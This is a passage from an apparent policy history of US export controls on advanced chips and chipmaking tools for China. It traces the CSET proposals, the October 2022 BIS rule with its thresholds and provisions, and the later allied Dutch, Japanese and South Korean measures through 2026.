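| 28 nm | 13 times | $7.5 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 16 nm | 5 times | $1.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
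| 5 nm | Less than 2 times | None | Minimal |

In April 2020 Khan and Flynn favoured a 45-nanometre cutoff for lithography. By January 2021 Khan thought a cutoff of 28 or 16 nanometres was more likely to last, since SMIC already had a lot of capacity around 40 nanometres and controls would do little about it in the near term. A 5-nanometre cutoff would cost the toolmakers almost nothing but would hardly constrain China.

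The last column is based on Khan's estimate that factories in China would spend $13.2 billion on equipment in 2021. Khan expected firms from the three allied countries to get 94 percent of that. At gross margins of 45 percent, their gross profit would be about $5.6 billion a year, or $11.2 billion over two years. Tools for 28 nanometres and below made up 56.4 percent of the spending, so their share of the two-year profit would be $6.3 billion. Khan proposed that governments give the firms the same amount in research funding, partly to win over the allies.

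Khan assumed that the world would want the same number of chips wherever they were made, so any factory China did not build would go up in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States, and the toolmakers would equip it instead. This is plausible in the long run, but it probably understates the toolmakers' lost sales. Chinese subsidies were paying for more machines than the market needed, as Khan acknowledged, and no other buyers would replace those orders.

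Khan applied the opposite reasoning to finished chips. A chip designer that loses its Chinese customers does not get them back when a factory moves to Taiwan. Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while Beijing's subsidies to its own industry came to about $15 billion. Khan therefore warned that broad chip controls could "severely and irreparably harm" the American industry. Khan and Flynn also favoured continued sales because Chinese companies that could buy good foreign chips would have less need of Chinese factories. The CSET papers proposed denying chips to the Chinese military, surveillance agencies and supercomputing centres while letting ordinary companies buy them. The October 2022 rule went much further and cut off all of China from the most powerful AI chips.

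The papers raised some issues that later came into dispute. Khan observed that a Chinese customer could use a US shell company to rent computing power from an American cloud provider, without any chip crossing a border, and suggested identity checks for large purchases. Khan was less accurate about Chinese retaliation. He considered the possibility of limits on exports of rare earths and gallium but judged drastic action unlikely, and China has since restricted a growing range of critical minerals.

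### The commission's two-generation lead

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study how AI would affect national security, made similar proposals. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and CSET's director, Jason Matheny, was a member. Its final report in 2021 recommended export controls on China and called for the United States to stay at least two generations ahead in advanced chips.

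By Khan's count, SMIC's 14-nanometre process was already three generations behind the 5-nanometre chips of TSMC and Samsung. The goal of a two-generation lead alone would therefore have let China advance to 10 nanometres at once, and further each time the frontier moved. CSET's cutoffs would have stayed fixed, so the gap would have grown. The goal was more demanding for the United States on its own. Intel owned the most advanced plants on American soil and called its best process 10 nanometres, so a national lead would have required new factories at home as well as controls on China.

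Biden officials later decided that a two-generation lead was not enough. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), which interviewed 33 of them for a history of the administration's China policy, reports that they expected China to combine older chips into systems as powerful as those built from new ones, however much money and electricity this took. CSET had not accounted for this in its argument about cost, and it led the officials to a stricter policy than either the commission or CSET had proposed.

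### What the critics said

In May 2020, James Lewis argued in CSIS's *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China* that overly broad restrictions would hurt the United States more than China. He expected China to eventually make its own chips, as Japan and South Korea had, because it had invested for decades and had a strong technical workforce. He also argued that its dependence on the West was already shrinking.

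The chip industry had a similar fear about lost sales. In March 2020 the Boston Consulting Group predicted in a study, *How Restricting Trade with China Could End US Semiconductor Leadership*, that broad controls would send the American industry into decline. The firm was close to the chip companies, and later that year it published another chip study with their trade association. The worry was still reasonable. By Khan's figures, China supplied 29 percent of revenue at Applied Materials, 27 percent at Intel and 24 percent at Nvidia. After the Huawei listing in 2019, lost sales reduced median revenue at the top American chip firms by 4 to 9 percent.

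Khan replied that the Boston study assumed the United States would act alone, though he did not dispute what it said would happen in that case. When the United States alone restricted satellite exports, companies in allied countries took the business, and Khan wrote that controls on chip technology should either include every producing country or not go ahead. The two sides were therefore closer than the titles of their papers suggest, and they differed mainly on whether the Netherlands and Japan would join. The United States imposed controls in October 2022, before those two countries had agreed to do so.

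In April 2020 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, published *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020), which called on the leading democracies to take a new approach to exporting high-end technology, using chips as the example. That December, CNAS's *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020) warned that American controls were becoming less useful because officials still used them as if the United States dominated technology as it once had. In *The Missing Chips*, the economist Chad Bown (2021) was blunter, calling the Trump administration's approach to the supply chain "clumsy".

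CSET wanted China to depend on imported chips and proposed denying it chipmaking tools. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Treasury officials in the Biden administration also valued dependence but thought continued sales would preserve it. They expected China to catch up regardless, and to do so faster if Washington gave it a reason. Their argument depends largely on how hard China was already trying. If Beijing was going to replace foreign suppliers as fast as it could anyway, American restraint would do little to preserve its dependence.

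### From Georgetown to the White House

Matheny joined the White House in 2021 as a deputy assistant to the president, working across the National Security Council and the science policy office. Chhabra became the Council's senior director for technology and national security. Khan joined Chhabra's team that spring, and Buchanan also moved to the White House. Chris McGuire, a State Department official who had been the AI commission's director of research, also joined the Council.

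The Wire China reports that officials received instructions to start work on controls for chipmaking tools as early as the presidential transition. McGuire and Chhabra, with the Council's economics staff, led the search for the chokepoints and the legal means to use them. By the summer of 2021, the technology staff had set out their approach in an internal strategy paper. The Principals Committee, the cabinet-level body that prepares national security decisions for the president, approved it.

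The rule took more than another year. In the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan credited Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, with giving the group "a lot of rope" when most of the government was busy with COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Buchanan also recalled that when he made a point in a meeting, a colleague replied that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory, but they were now dealing with practice.

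This is much better evidence of influence than exists for the contractor's report on SMIC. The people who proposed controls on tools went on to design them. Buchanan has said so directly, telling ChinaTalk that many of the group had written about the idea in 2019 and 2020, long before the government acted. Gregory Allen of CSIS, who was not part of the group, told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential outside institutions on the subject. Former officials have an interest in exaggerating their role, and the Carnegie Endowment cautions that its interviews may contain some self-aggrandisement, but the careers and papers are on the public record.

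### Open Philanthropy's money and the question of motive

CSET started with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main concerns include catastrophic risks from advanced AI. After the October 2022 rule, critics linked the grant to the policy. A 2023 article in the socialist magazine Jacobin charged that "longtermists", people who give great moral weight to the distant future and so to preventing human extinction, had strongly influenced the controls and were pushing the United States into a new cold war. It noted that Matheny had worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre of longtermist research, and that Flynn had helped run an AI governance group there. Matheny and Khan had both urged chip controls in testimony to Congress.

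The links are real, and worry about AI did shape the policy. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Biden officials saw the restrictions as essential to winning the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. But wanting to win that race is different from fearing that AI will get out of control, and someone with that fear might well prefer that nobody raced. The CSET papers deal mainly with China's military, surveillance and subsidies. Concern about losing control of AI appears most clearly in a one-page proposal in Khan's 2021 paper to monitor sales of AI chips and restrict developers whose carelessness could start "a race to the bottom" on safety.

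Buchanan denies that the controls depended on any belief about AGI. Officials justified them by pointing to nuclear weapons and code-breaking, which need powerful chips whether or not AI becomes much more capable, and Buchanan says this justification was entirely true. As a former official, he has an interest in saying so, but his account fits what else is known about the decision. The Pentagon backed the controls because it feared that the Chinese military was catching up, and critics have not shown that Sullivan or Biden, who had the final say, had ties to CSET's funder.

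The timing is also evidence against the idea that a small movement steered the policy. The Trump administration had pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from shipping an EUV machine to China, and the Dutch let the licence lapse in 2019, before CSET had published any of these papers. Khan and Flynn called that decision "a commendable start" to their own approach. The same administration then expanded the product rule for Huawei and added SMIC to the Entity List. CSET was also not the only group to propose controls on tools. CSIS's *AI Export Controls for National Security*, written while Mark Esper was Trump's defence secretary, called chipmaking equipment perhaps the best opportunity to slow rivals' progress in AI.

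The US government would probably have tightened its controls on Chinese chipmaking without Open Philanthropy's money. The researchers likely had more influence on the timing and the focus on computing power. Buchanan is proud that the government acted before "the whole world woke up" to AI. The dates support his account, since the rule came out on October 7, 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

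## The rule of October 7, 2022

### The argument inside the government

The National Security Council's technology staff had a first plan for the new controls by late 2021, but BIS did not publish the rule until October 7, 2022. Part of the delay came from a dispute between departments. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials agreed that the United States needed some controls but disagreed about how far to go and how well they would work. The Council and the departments of Defense, State and Energy wanted broad controls. The Treasury argued hardest for narrower ones, with support from the US Trade Representative's office and some of the leadership at Commerce, which would have to write the rule.

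The Council's staff thought that AI would improve exponentially as computing power grew, so a small restriction early on would have a large effect later. The Pentagon had a more immediate worry about the Chinese military. These officials expected the controls to damage relations with Beijing and accepted the damage.

Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and Deputy Secretary Wally Adeyemo did not trust Beijing either, given its record of stealing intellectual property and breaking promises. But they expected a cutoff to speed up the development of China's own chip industry, and thought Washington would have more leverage in future AI talks if Chinese systems still ran on American technology. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned toward this view.

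The Council's staff replied that President Xi Jinping was already replacing American suppliers, so continued sales would mainly help the Chinese military develop AI faster. Chris McGuire, one of the planners, later wrote that engagement had helped to "build up Chinese firms that proceeded to toss the foreign competitors out". The two sides were partly talking about different periods. Both would be right if controls set China back for several years but left it with a stronger chip industry in the end.

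Commerce was divided. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, had spent most of his career at the Pentagon. At an event three weeks after the rule came out, he said that "we do not balance trade with national security" (CNAS, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022). It was his job by then to defend the rule, but his remark was far from the Treasury's position.

President Biden sided with the Council. The Carnegie Endowment reports that he thought it common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. Because of the dispute, however, officials chose a more cautious rollout and planned to update the controls every year as chips improved.

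### What the companies wanted

Chip companies lobbied hard against the controls. A member of the Council's staff, who opposed Nvidia on the issue, told the Carnegie Endowment that the company's effort was a "scorched-earth campaign". A former Commerce official told The Wire China that Nvidia "wanted no line to be drawn", and that if it had argued about where to draw the line instead, it might have had more influence over the decision.

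What the toolmakers wanted is less clear. The Carnegie Endowment says they were generally more supportive than the chipmakers because they depended less on China. That explanation is hard to accept, since by Khan's figures China supplied a larger share of revenue at Applied Materials than at Nvidia. The Wire China reports that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA complained that the controls were holding them back against foreign rivals, and hired a well-known lobbyist's firm. The two accounts may cover different periods, as most of these complaints seem to date from after the rule. One person who knew of the toolmakers' talks with the administration said they had played "a very smart game". They cooperated enough to convince officials that narrow rules would work, and kept doing a lot of business in China.

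Officials drafted much of the rule in secret so that Beijing would not learn how far it went. The secrecy also limited what companies could say about the details. Estevez claimed that most of the rule was not a complete shock to industry, but The Wire China reports that it surprised Nvidia.

### Why the government acted in the autumn of 2022

Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, according to The Wire China, so the quarrel with the Treasury probably does not explain all of the remaining delay. Talks with Japan and the Netherlands, which US officials hoped would adopt similar controls, were moving slowly. Meanwhile, Nvidia was preparing for full production of the H100, an AI chip much more powerful than its best at the time, the A100. Officials wanted the controls in place before Chinese companies could buy the H100.

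On August 2, Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In the week after the visit, China sent almost 200 aircraft into the island's air defence zone and fired missiles into the surrounding waters. One official told the Carnegie Endowment that this reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". Another told The Wire China that the controls were not a direct response, but that the military exercises had "clarified" the need to act quickly. The visit therefore helps to explain the timing of the rule more than its content, which officials had been planning for more than a year. Because relations were already so bad, officials probably also expected the controls to do less diplomatic damage.

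Before issuing the rule, BIS told Nvidia by letter on August 26 that it needed a licence to sell the A100 or the H100, or systems containing them, to China or Russia, according to a company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that equalled the A100 in peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips, as ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* reported. AMD received a similar letter. McGregor (2022), in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*, wrote that Nvidia could lose up to $400 million.

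For five weeks, the public knew only about the letters, and many critics thought the policy would be self-defeating. Chinese designers of AI chips had struggled to find customers because Nvidia's chips were better and came with software that programmers already used. By one estimate, Nvidia had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. Critics reasoned that if Nvidia could no longer sell its best chips there, its customers would buy from Chinese designers, who could use the money to improve. In CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, Gregory Allen accepted this reasoning but argued that it applied only if the US restricted nothing but chips. The full rule also made it much harder for Chinese designers to get advanced chips made, whether in China or abroad.

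Others thought Washington should have waited. The computing power needed to train an AI model was doubling about every ten months, so a later cutoff might have hurt China more. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, replied that nobody could forecast well how much more a later cutoff would hurt, partly because researchers might find ways to train models with less computing power. That is a fair answer to the case for waiting, but the same possibility weakens the case for the controls, which would matter less if AI needed fewer chips.

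### "As large of a lead as possible"

On September 16, between the letters and the rule, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, dropped the old goal of staying a couple of generations ahead. He said the United States must now "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He was speaking at an event hosted by the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt had set up to continue the work of the commission on AI. The commission had set its goal of a two-generation lead only a year earlier.

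Sullivan also cited the war in Ukraine, where he said export controls had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment. To him, this showed that controls could wear down an opponent as well as keep technology from it. Planning for China had also influenced the Russia policy. According to The Wire China, Sullivan asked at a Christmas party in 2021 why the government should not use the foreign direct product rule on Russia if it was going to use it on China. The government applied the rule to Russia after the invasion two months later.

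Sullivan called the overall approach "small yard, high fence", meaning that the government would restrict only a few critical technologies, but tightly. Biden similarly told his staff to "use a scalpel" on the chip controls, but to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China in general.

The phrase is not in the September speech, and it fits awkwardly with the goal of keeping the largest possible lead. A small yard means controlling few technologies, but to keep that lead in advanced computing alone, the government had to control the chips, the machines that make them, the parts for those machines and the engineers who service them. A former senior official told the Carnegie Endowment that the phrase meant "too many things to too many people".

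Estevez said the yard was still small because China could go on making ordinary chips, at 28 nanometres and above, for products such as washing machines and car airbags. Asked whether he weighed the harm to China's economy, he said it could be a consideration but national security would outweigh it. In practice, the doctrine protected trade in older chips but set no clear limit to controls on AI computing.

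### The chip threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the measure as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. The limits on tools and factories applied immediately, those on American staff from October 12, and those on chips and supercomputers from October 21. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justifies the measure on the grounds that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens.

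For chips, BIS added a new entry to the Commerce Control List. A chip falls under it only if it meets both of these conditions:

- It can exchange data with other chips, apart from memory, at a total of 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions.
- Its computing score is 4,800 or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. (BIS later named this measure total processing performance.)

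Multiplying by bit length puts chips that work with long and short numbers on one scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 600 × 8 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a chip can work in several ways, its highest score counts. Computers that contain a controlled chip also need a licence.

BIS included a test of link speed because developers train large AI models on many chips at once, and those chips must constantly exchange results. Allen explains that the test was meant to limit the controls to chips for data centres and supercomputers. China could still buy powerful chips for games consoles, which work mostly alone and do not need such fast links.

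Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes per second, so it narrowly met both conditions. BIS had already used the A100 as the benchmark in its August letter and seems to have set the thresholds with this chip in mind.

Nvidia then made a version for China, the A800, with the same computing power but with links cut to 400 gigabytes per second. Its score of 4,992 was still above the limit, but its links were too slow to meet the other condition, so Nvidia could sell it to most Chinese companies without a licence. The slower links added some time when many chips trained a model together, but for a Chinese AI company this was a much smaller loss than going back to an older generation of chips. Nvidia could avoid the rule easily because BIS had required both conditions, and a year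 later BIS dropped the link test.

BIS reviews licence applications for controlled chips under a presumption of denial, even if the buyer is an American company with a data centre in China. It expected the rule to add about 1,700 applications a year, about 1,600 of them for chips and related items. These numbers do not show how much trade the rule stopped because, as Estevez pointed out, companies do not apply when they know BIS will refuse. To protect supply chains, BIS let companies from most countries outside China keep assembling and testing the chips in China until April 2023, as long as the final customers were elsewhere.

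### Supercomputers

A buyer can also build a powerful machine from many weaker chips, so BIS restricted exports for use in supercomputers. It defined these as systems that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. That volume is roughly a 6,400-square-foot hall with racks six and a half feet high.

Suppose a chip is below the AI threshold and performs 20 trillion 64-bit operations per second, about the A800's maximum. If a Chinese company puts 5,000 of them in one such hall, together they perform 100 quadrillion operations per second and count as a supercomputer. A seller who knows about the plan needs a licence for each chip and for many other parts. This part of the rule does not apply if the company spreads the chips across several sites or the seller does not know what they are for. The control was therefore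 easiest to enforce against well-known projects such as China's national supercomputing centres.

### Factories and the machines they need

BIS drew the line for chip factories according to what a factory makes. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its goods will help to develop or produce chips at a Chinese factory that makes any of the following:

- Logic chips, such as processors, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the chip instead of lying flat.
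- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at 18 nanometres or below.
- NAND, the flash memory that stores files, with 128 or more layers of memory cells.

This closed the "uniquely required" gap in the 2020 SMIC listing, because it no longer mattered what else a tool could make. An American company needed a licence to sell even an ordinary pump to SMIC's 14-nanometre factory, and could expect a refusal. It could still sell the same pump to an unlisted Chinese factory that made only 28-nanometre logic chips. Sellers of chipmaking goods also needed a licence if they did not know which chips the factory made, so they could not avoid the requirement by not asking.

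Allen concludes that the US government was trying to shut down SMIC's 14-nanometre line and the most advanced lines of the memory maker YMTC. That goes beyond keeping China behind, since these lines were already running. But China had expected controls and had bought far more equipment than it needed at the time, and Allen could not yet say how much that would help.

The rule is less strict for foreign-owned factories in China. If the owner is based in the United States or certain allied countries, BIS reviews license applications case by case. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix obtained one-year permissions to keep supplying their Chinese plants, according to CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*.

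BIS also listed 11 types of tool that need a licence for any factory in China, whatever it makes. All of them deposit thin layers of material, such as cobalt or tungsten, on a wafer. Estevez said that only American companies made these tools. Rasser and Wolf thought this advantage would be short-lived, because Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASM International of the Netherlands could develop substitutes within months. The list includes no lithography machines, and the United States still needed Dutch cooperation to restrict China's access to the most advanced ones.

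China might respond by building its own tools, so BIS also required a licence for any item that a seller knows will help to develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China. Rasser and Wolf noted that this control covers equipment for old chips as well as new ones. It can also affect a foreign toolmaker that has parts made in China for machines it will sell elsewhere. But they wrote that it left out foreign-made parts shipped from outside the United States.

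### American engineers

Chip factories depend on visiting or resident engineers to adjust and repair their machines. BIS therefore barred "US persons", who include American citizens, permanent residents and companies, from doing any of the following without a licence: shipping goods to China's advanced chip factories, arranging such shipments or servicing the factories' equipment. The ban applied even to goods outside US export rules. An American working for a Dutch toolmaker, for example, could no longer repair a Dutch machine in an advanced YMTC factory. The ban also covered machines that American companies had built in Singapore and Malaysia and shipped to SMIC without a licence.

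The legal basis was unusual. The Export Control Reform Act lets the government control what Americans do to support foreign weapons of mass destruction. Before October 2022, this generally applied only to people who knew they were helping such a programme. BIS now gave notice that any help with making advanced chips in China could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, because China shares civilian technology with its military. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that the planners had taken the existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go".

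Companies responded to this part of the rule within days. ASML reportedly told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and other equipment suppliers began withdrawing people from Chinese factories. CSIS reported that at least 43 senior executives at Chinese chip companies were American citizens who might have to choose between their jobs and their citizenship. Estevez could not say how many people the ban affected, and said that BIS had not been trying to "go after the billing clerk". The day after he spoke, BIS published guidance in its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022).

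Rasser and Wolf called the ban a "quiet masterstroke" because it hurt production lines that already had their machines, which a ban on new sales could not do. Its weakness was that Japanese and Dutch engineers could do the same work if they were employed by non-American companies. Rasser and Wolf doubted that the Japanese and Dutch governments would agree to a similar ban.

### The new product rules

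TSMC makes Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, so a control on exports from the United States alone would have missed most of them. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule, which it had first aimed at Huawei in 2020, in three ways:

- Any foreign-made chip above the AI threshold needs a licence if it is bound for China and American technology, software or equipment was used to make it.
- The same applies to a wider range of goods if they are for a Chinese supercomputer.
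- For 28 Chinese companies and institutions already on the Entity List, nearly any chip made with the specified American technology needs a licence, however weak it is. They include supercomputing centres, the server maker Sugon, military-linked universities, and AI companies such as SenseTime and Megvii.

Suppose a Chinese start-up designs its own AI chip with a score of 5,000 and links of 600 gigabytes per second, and asks TSMC to make it. TSMC's factory uses American equipment, so TSMC needs a licence to send the finished chip to China and can expect a refusal. The start-up cannot avoid this by promising to sell the chip only in Europe. If it developed the design with American software, it needs a licence even to send the production data out of China. BIS explained that Chinese companies had designed chips that were later diverted to military uses.

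If the same start-up designs a weaker chip, TSMC can make it without a licence, unless the start-up is one of the 28 or the chip is for a supercomputer. Allen was surprised that the 28 did not include Cambricon, a leading Chinese designer of AI chips whose customers supplied supercomputers to the Chinese military.

### Research recommendations and the final rule

The table compares the rule with the main proposals from CSET and the commission on AI in 2020 and 2021.

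| Issue | Earlier recommendation | Rule of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for advanced logic factories | Khan: presumption of denial, with a cutoff at 28 or 16 nm | Presumption of denial at 16/14 nm and below, with exceptions for allied owners |
| Lithography machines | Khan: Dutch and Japanese controls on immersion scanners | None on the new list of tools |
| Allies | Khan: include every producing country or do not go ahead | The United States acted alone |
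| American lead | AI commission: at least two generations | "As large of a lead as possible", with fixed limits for factories |
| Military, surveillance and supercomputing buyers | CSET papers: deny them chips | Controls on all supercomputers and a wider product rule for 28 bodies |
| AI chips for ordinary Chinese companies | CSET papers: keep selling | Presumption of denial above the threshold |
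| Renting computing power | Khan: identity checks for large cloud purchases | No new control |

The closest match is on tools, and Khan was on the Council's staff while it planned the controls. Estevez also used the same phrase as Khan, "skin in the game", to explain why the United States had gone first. In its reasons for the rule, BIS cited earlier Entity List decisions and the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, but no think tank.

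The rule departed from the research mainly on finished chips. CSET had wanted China to stay dependent on imported chips, but BIS cut off the most powerful AI chips as well as the tools. On this point the papers' position was closer to the Treasury's than to that of the Council's staff, even though former CSET researchers were leading the Council's effort. Doug O'Laughlin of the research firm SemiAnalysis told The Wire China that one of the biggest surprises was that American companies would not be selling AI chips to China "at all", though this was not quite true, since the A800 soon went on sale there.

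The planners had at least two reasons to go further than the papers. One was that bans on particular buyers had worked badly. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from selling its best Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology. Allen reports that the university still built leading supercomputers with the latest Xeons, which it obtained through shell companies. CSET's plan to sell to ordinary companies but not to the military depended on telling the two apart.

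The other reason was that a ban on tools takes years to have its full effect, because factories can keep using the machines they have. A Chinese AI company, however, could have used H100s as soon as Nvidia delivered them. If computing power mattered as much as the Council's staff believed, waiting for the tool controls to work would have let China train several generations of AI models on the best American chips.

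Khan had warned that broad chip controls could do lasting harm to American designers. The Carnegie Endowment doubts similar warnings from the industry because demand for advanced chips was growing elsewhere and factories could not make enough of them. That argument is stronger now than it was in October 2022, before the boom that followed ChatGPT.

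## Bringing in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

The United States acted alone in October 2022, so its rule restricted American toolmakers much more than their foreign competitors. A Chinese factory that could no longer buy an etching tool from Lam Research might get one from Tokyo Electron, and Washington had no American-made advanced lithography machines to withhold.

Parts raise a similar problem. McGuire (2025), a former White House official who helped plan the controls, told a House subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation* that the United States and Japan are the two largest suppliers of the subsystems inside chipmaking tools. Toolmakers often design their machines to take parts from several vendors, so a Chinese toolmaker that can no longer buy American pumps may be able to use Japanese ones.

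But the allies also depend on the United States. According to McGuire, ASML's and Tokyo Electron's advanced machines need components that only American firms make. Washington could therefore either persuade the allies to write their own controls or use its product rules to control their companies directly. So far it has mostly relied on persuasion.

### The Dutch and Japanese rules

From 2018, the Trump administration pressed the Dutch to withhold ASML's EUV machines from China. This was a fairly small request, since it concerned one company and one product that China did not yet have. The Dutch also needed no new rule, because exporting the machine already required a licence, which they let lapse in 2019.

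After October 2022 the United States wanted much broader controls, including on deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that ASML was already selling to China. In January 2023 US, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an agreement in Washington. They did not publish its terms, so outsiders had to infer them from the rules that Japan and the Netherlands then issued.

Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export controls in 2023. Exporters need a licence for this equipment, which the Japanese government may still grant, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2025 Japan extended its list to advanced chips, more lithography equipment and the cooling systems used in making quantum computers.

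The Netherlands introduced its rules in stages in 2023 and 2024. ASML now needs a licence to sell its more advanced DUV machines to China, to service them after the sale, and to supply spare parts and software updates for them. It can still sell its older DUV lines there without a licence.

Washington kept up some pressure between these stages. In October 2023 BIS tried to reach ASML by setting the de minimis threshold for certain advanced lithography machines at zero, so a single controlled American part could bring a Dutch scanner under US law if it was going to an advanced Chinese factory. The rule did not apply if the exporting country had its own controls on the machine. The Dutch government therefore regained the licensing decisions on more models when it extended its own controls to them in 2024.

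China used the time to buy chipmaking machines. McGuire reports that Chinese customers took 15 to 20 of ASML's immersion DUV machines a year in 2021 and 2022, but 90 in 2024, which was 70 percent of the company's worldwide sales of that type. These sales are probably the most important gap in the allied controls, because factories can use the machines to make 7-nanometre chips. McGuire says that the US and allied lists of tools controlled for all of China largely match and that both leave out some of these machines, so American policy has the same gap.

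### Where the three regimes differ

The larger differences concern who is buying and what happens after the sale.

| Issue | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is China named as a country of concern? | Yes | Not publicly | Not publicly |
| Public list of restricted Chinese companies | Entity List | None | No equivalent, though Japan lists some entities of potential concern |
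| Less advanced tools for advanced Chinese factories | Licence needed | Mostly free | Mostly free |
| Servicing at those factories | Americans need a licence | Licence needed for the more advanced DUV machines | Largely free |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Blocked for most of them | Free, except parts designed for controlled tools | Free, except parts designed for controlled tools |
| Re-export from a third country | Often needs a separate US licence | Generally no separate licence | Generally no separate licence |

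The country-neutral wording probably makes the rules easier to defend in Beijing, because neither government has to say publicly that it is restricting China. But it gives licensing officials much discretion, and outsiders cannot easily see how strict they are.

The lack of a company list matters most for factories that already have their main machines. SMIC South runs China's largest 7-nanometre production line. McGuire says the United States has cut it off from all American technology, but that it still receives allied tools and maintenance, which help it expand and make fewer faulty chips.

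McGuire says that the allies largely do not restrict servicing. This can be consistent with the Dutch licence requirement that the Congressional Research Service describes, because the requirement covers only some machines and the government can approve the work. According to McGuire, allied firms still have staff on site at SMIC and Huawei plants, and China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help. If so, a strict allied servicing rule could reduce China's existing output.

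Re-export rules determine whether a country's controls still apply after a tool has been shipped abroad. If a Japanese company legally sells a machine to a buyer in Singapore, the buyer can generally send it on to Shanghai without the Japanese government's approval. The United States, by contrast, claims authority over its goods wherever they go. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay BIS $252 million over 56 unlawful shipments to SMIC, worth about $126 million, that had gone through its subsidiary in South Korea.

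### Exemption as a reward

The United States has offered to exempt allies' companies from its product rules if the allies adopt similar controls. The zero threshold for lithography worked this way, as did the December 2024 product rule, which covers foreign-made tools but exempts those from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. South Korea is not among the 33, so its toolmakers must follow the American rule.

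The exemption is valuable to an ally. Without it, ASML would need permission from Washington for sales that the Dutch government had already approved. But the Biden administration gave the exemption to the Netherlands and Japan before they had matched the American controls on servicing, parts and less advanced tools. McGuire writes that the administration was still urging them to do so, and that large gaps remained after years of negotiation. Because Washington had already granted the exemption, it had less to offer in return for further changes, though it could still threaten to withdraw it.

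### Who got the sales

According to the Congressional Research Service, direct American exports of chipmaking tools to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to a peak of $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $2.3 billion in 2025. China's imports of such tools from all countries rose from $34.7 billion in 2022 to $50.4 billion in 2025. Taken alone, these figures suggest that foreign firms replaced American ones.

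However, the American figure counts only goods shipped directly from the United States, not tools that American companies make in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. China's imports from both countries increased. According to McGuire's figures for company sales, the three leading American toolmakers still sold more than $20 billion of tools to China in 2024, more than ASML (over $11.5 billion) and Tokyo Electron (over $5.5 billion) combined. Much of the fall in direct exports therefore probably reflects where the American companies built and shipped their machines.

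Better evidence of lost sales comes from the buyers that Washington restricted. McGuire cites a congressional investigation that found that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from Chinese customers off limits to American firms more than tripled between 2022 and 2024. Their total revenue from China grew by only half. Even the increase from restricted customers overstates American losses, because ASML's lithography machines have no American equivalent. Tokyo Electron's part of the increase is more likely to have come at the expense of Applied Materials and Lam Research.

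The same investigation found that five Chinese factories now under full American controls were among the top 30 customers of every major toolmaker in those years, including the American toolmakers. American companies could sell to some restricted factories through overseas subsidiaries, a gap that the December 2024 rule was meant to close. So allied governments were not the only reason Chinese factories kept getting tools.

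### South Korean and Taiwanese factories in China

South Korea matters to the controls mainly because two of its companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make many of their memory chips in China and need American tools to do so. BIS gave both companies one-year permissions after the October 2022 rule, and in 2023 it replaced these with validated end-user status, which had no end date. TSMC later obtained the same status for its plant in Nanjing.

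In September 2025 the Trump administration published its decision to remove the status from Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants, effective December 31, 2025. TSMC lost its status at the same time. BIS said the removals closed a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage. It said it would license what the plants needed to keep running, but that it did not intend to approve expansions or upgrades.

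Annual approvals replaced the open-ended status in 2026. Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of a Reuters report, says that both South Korean companies need American licences every year to install American-made equipment in China. It adds that they are still upgrading their Chinese plants to make more advanced memory, partly to meet demand from AI, and that Samsung says it is working closely with Washington. BIS may therefore be less opposed to upgrades than it first suggested.

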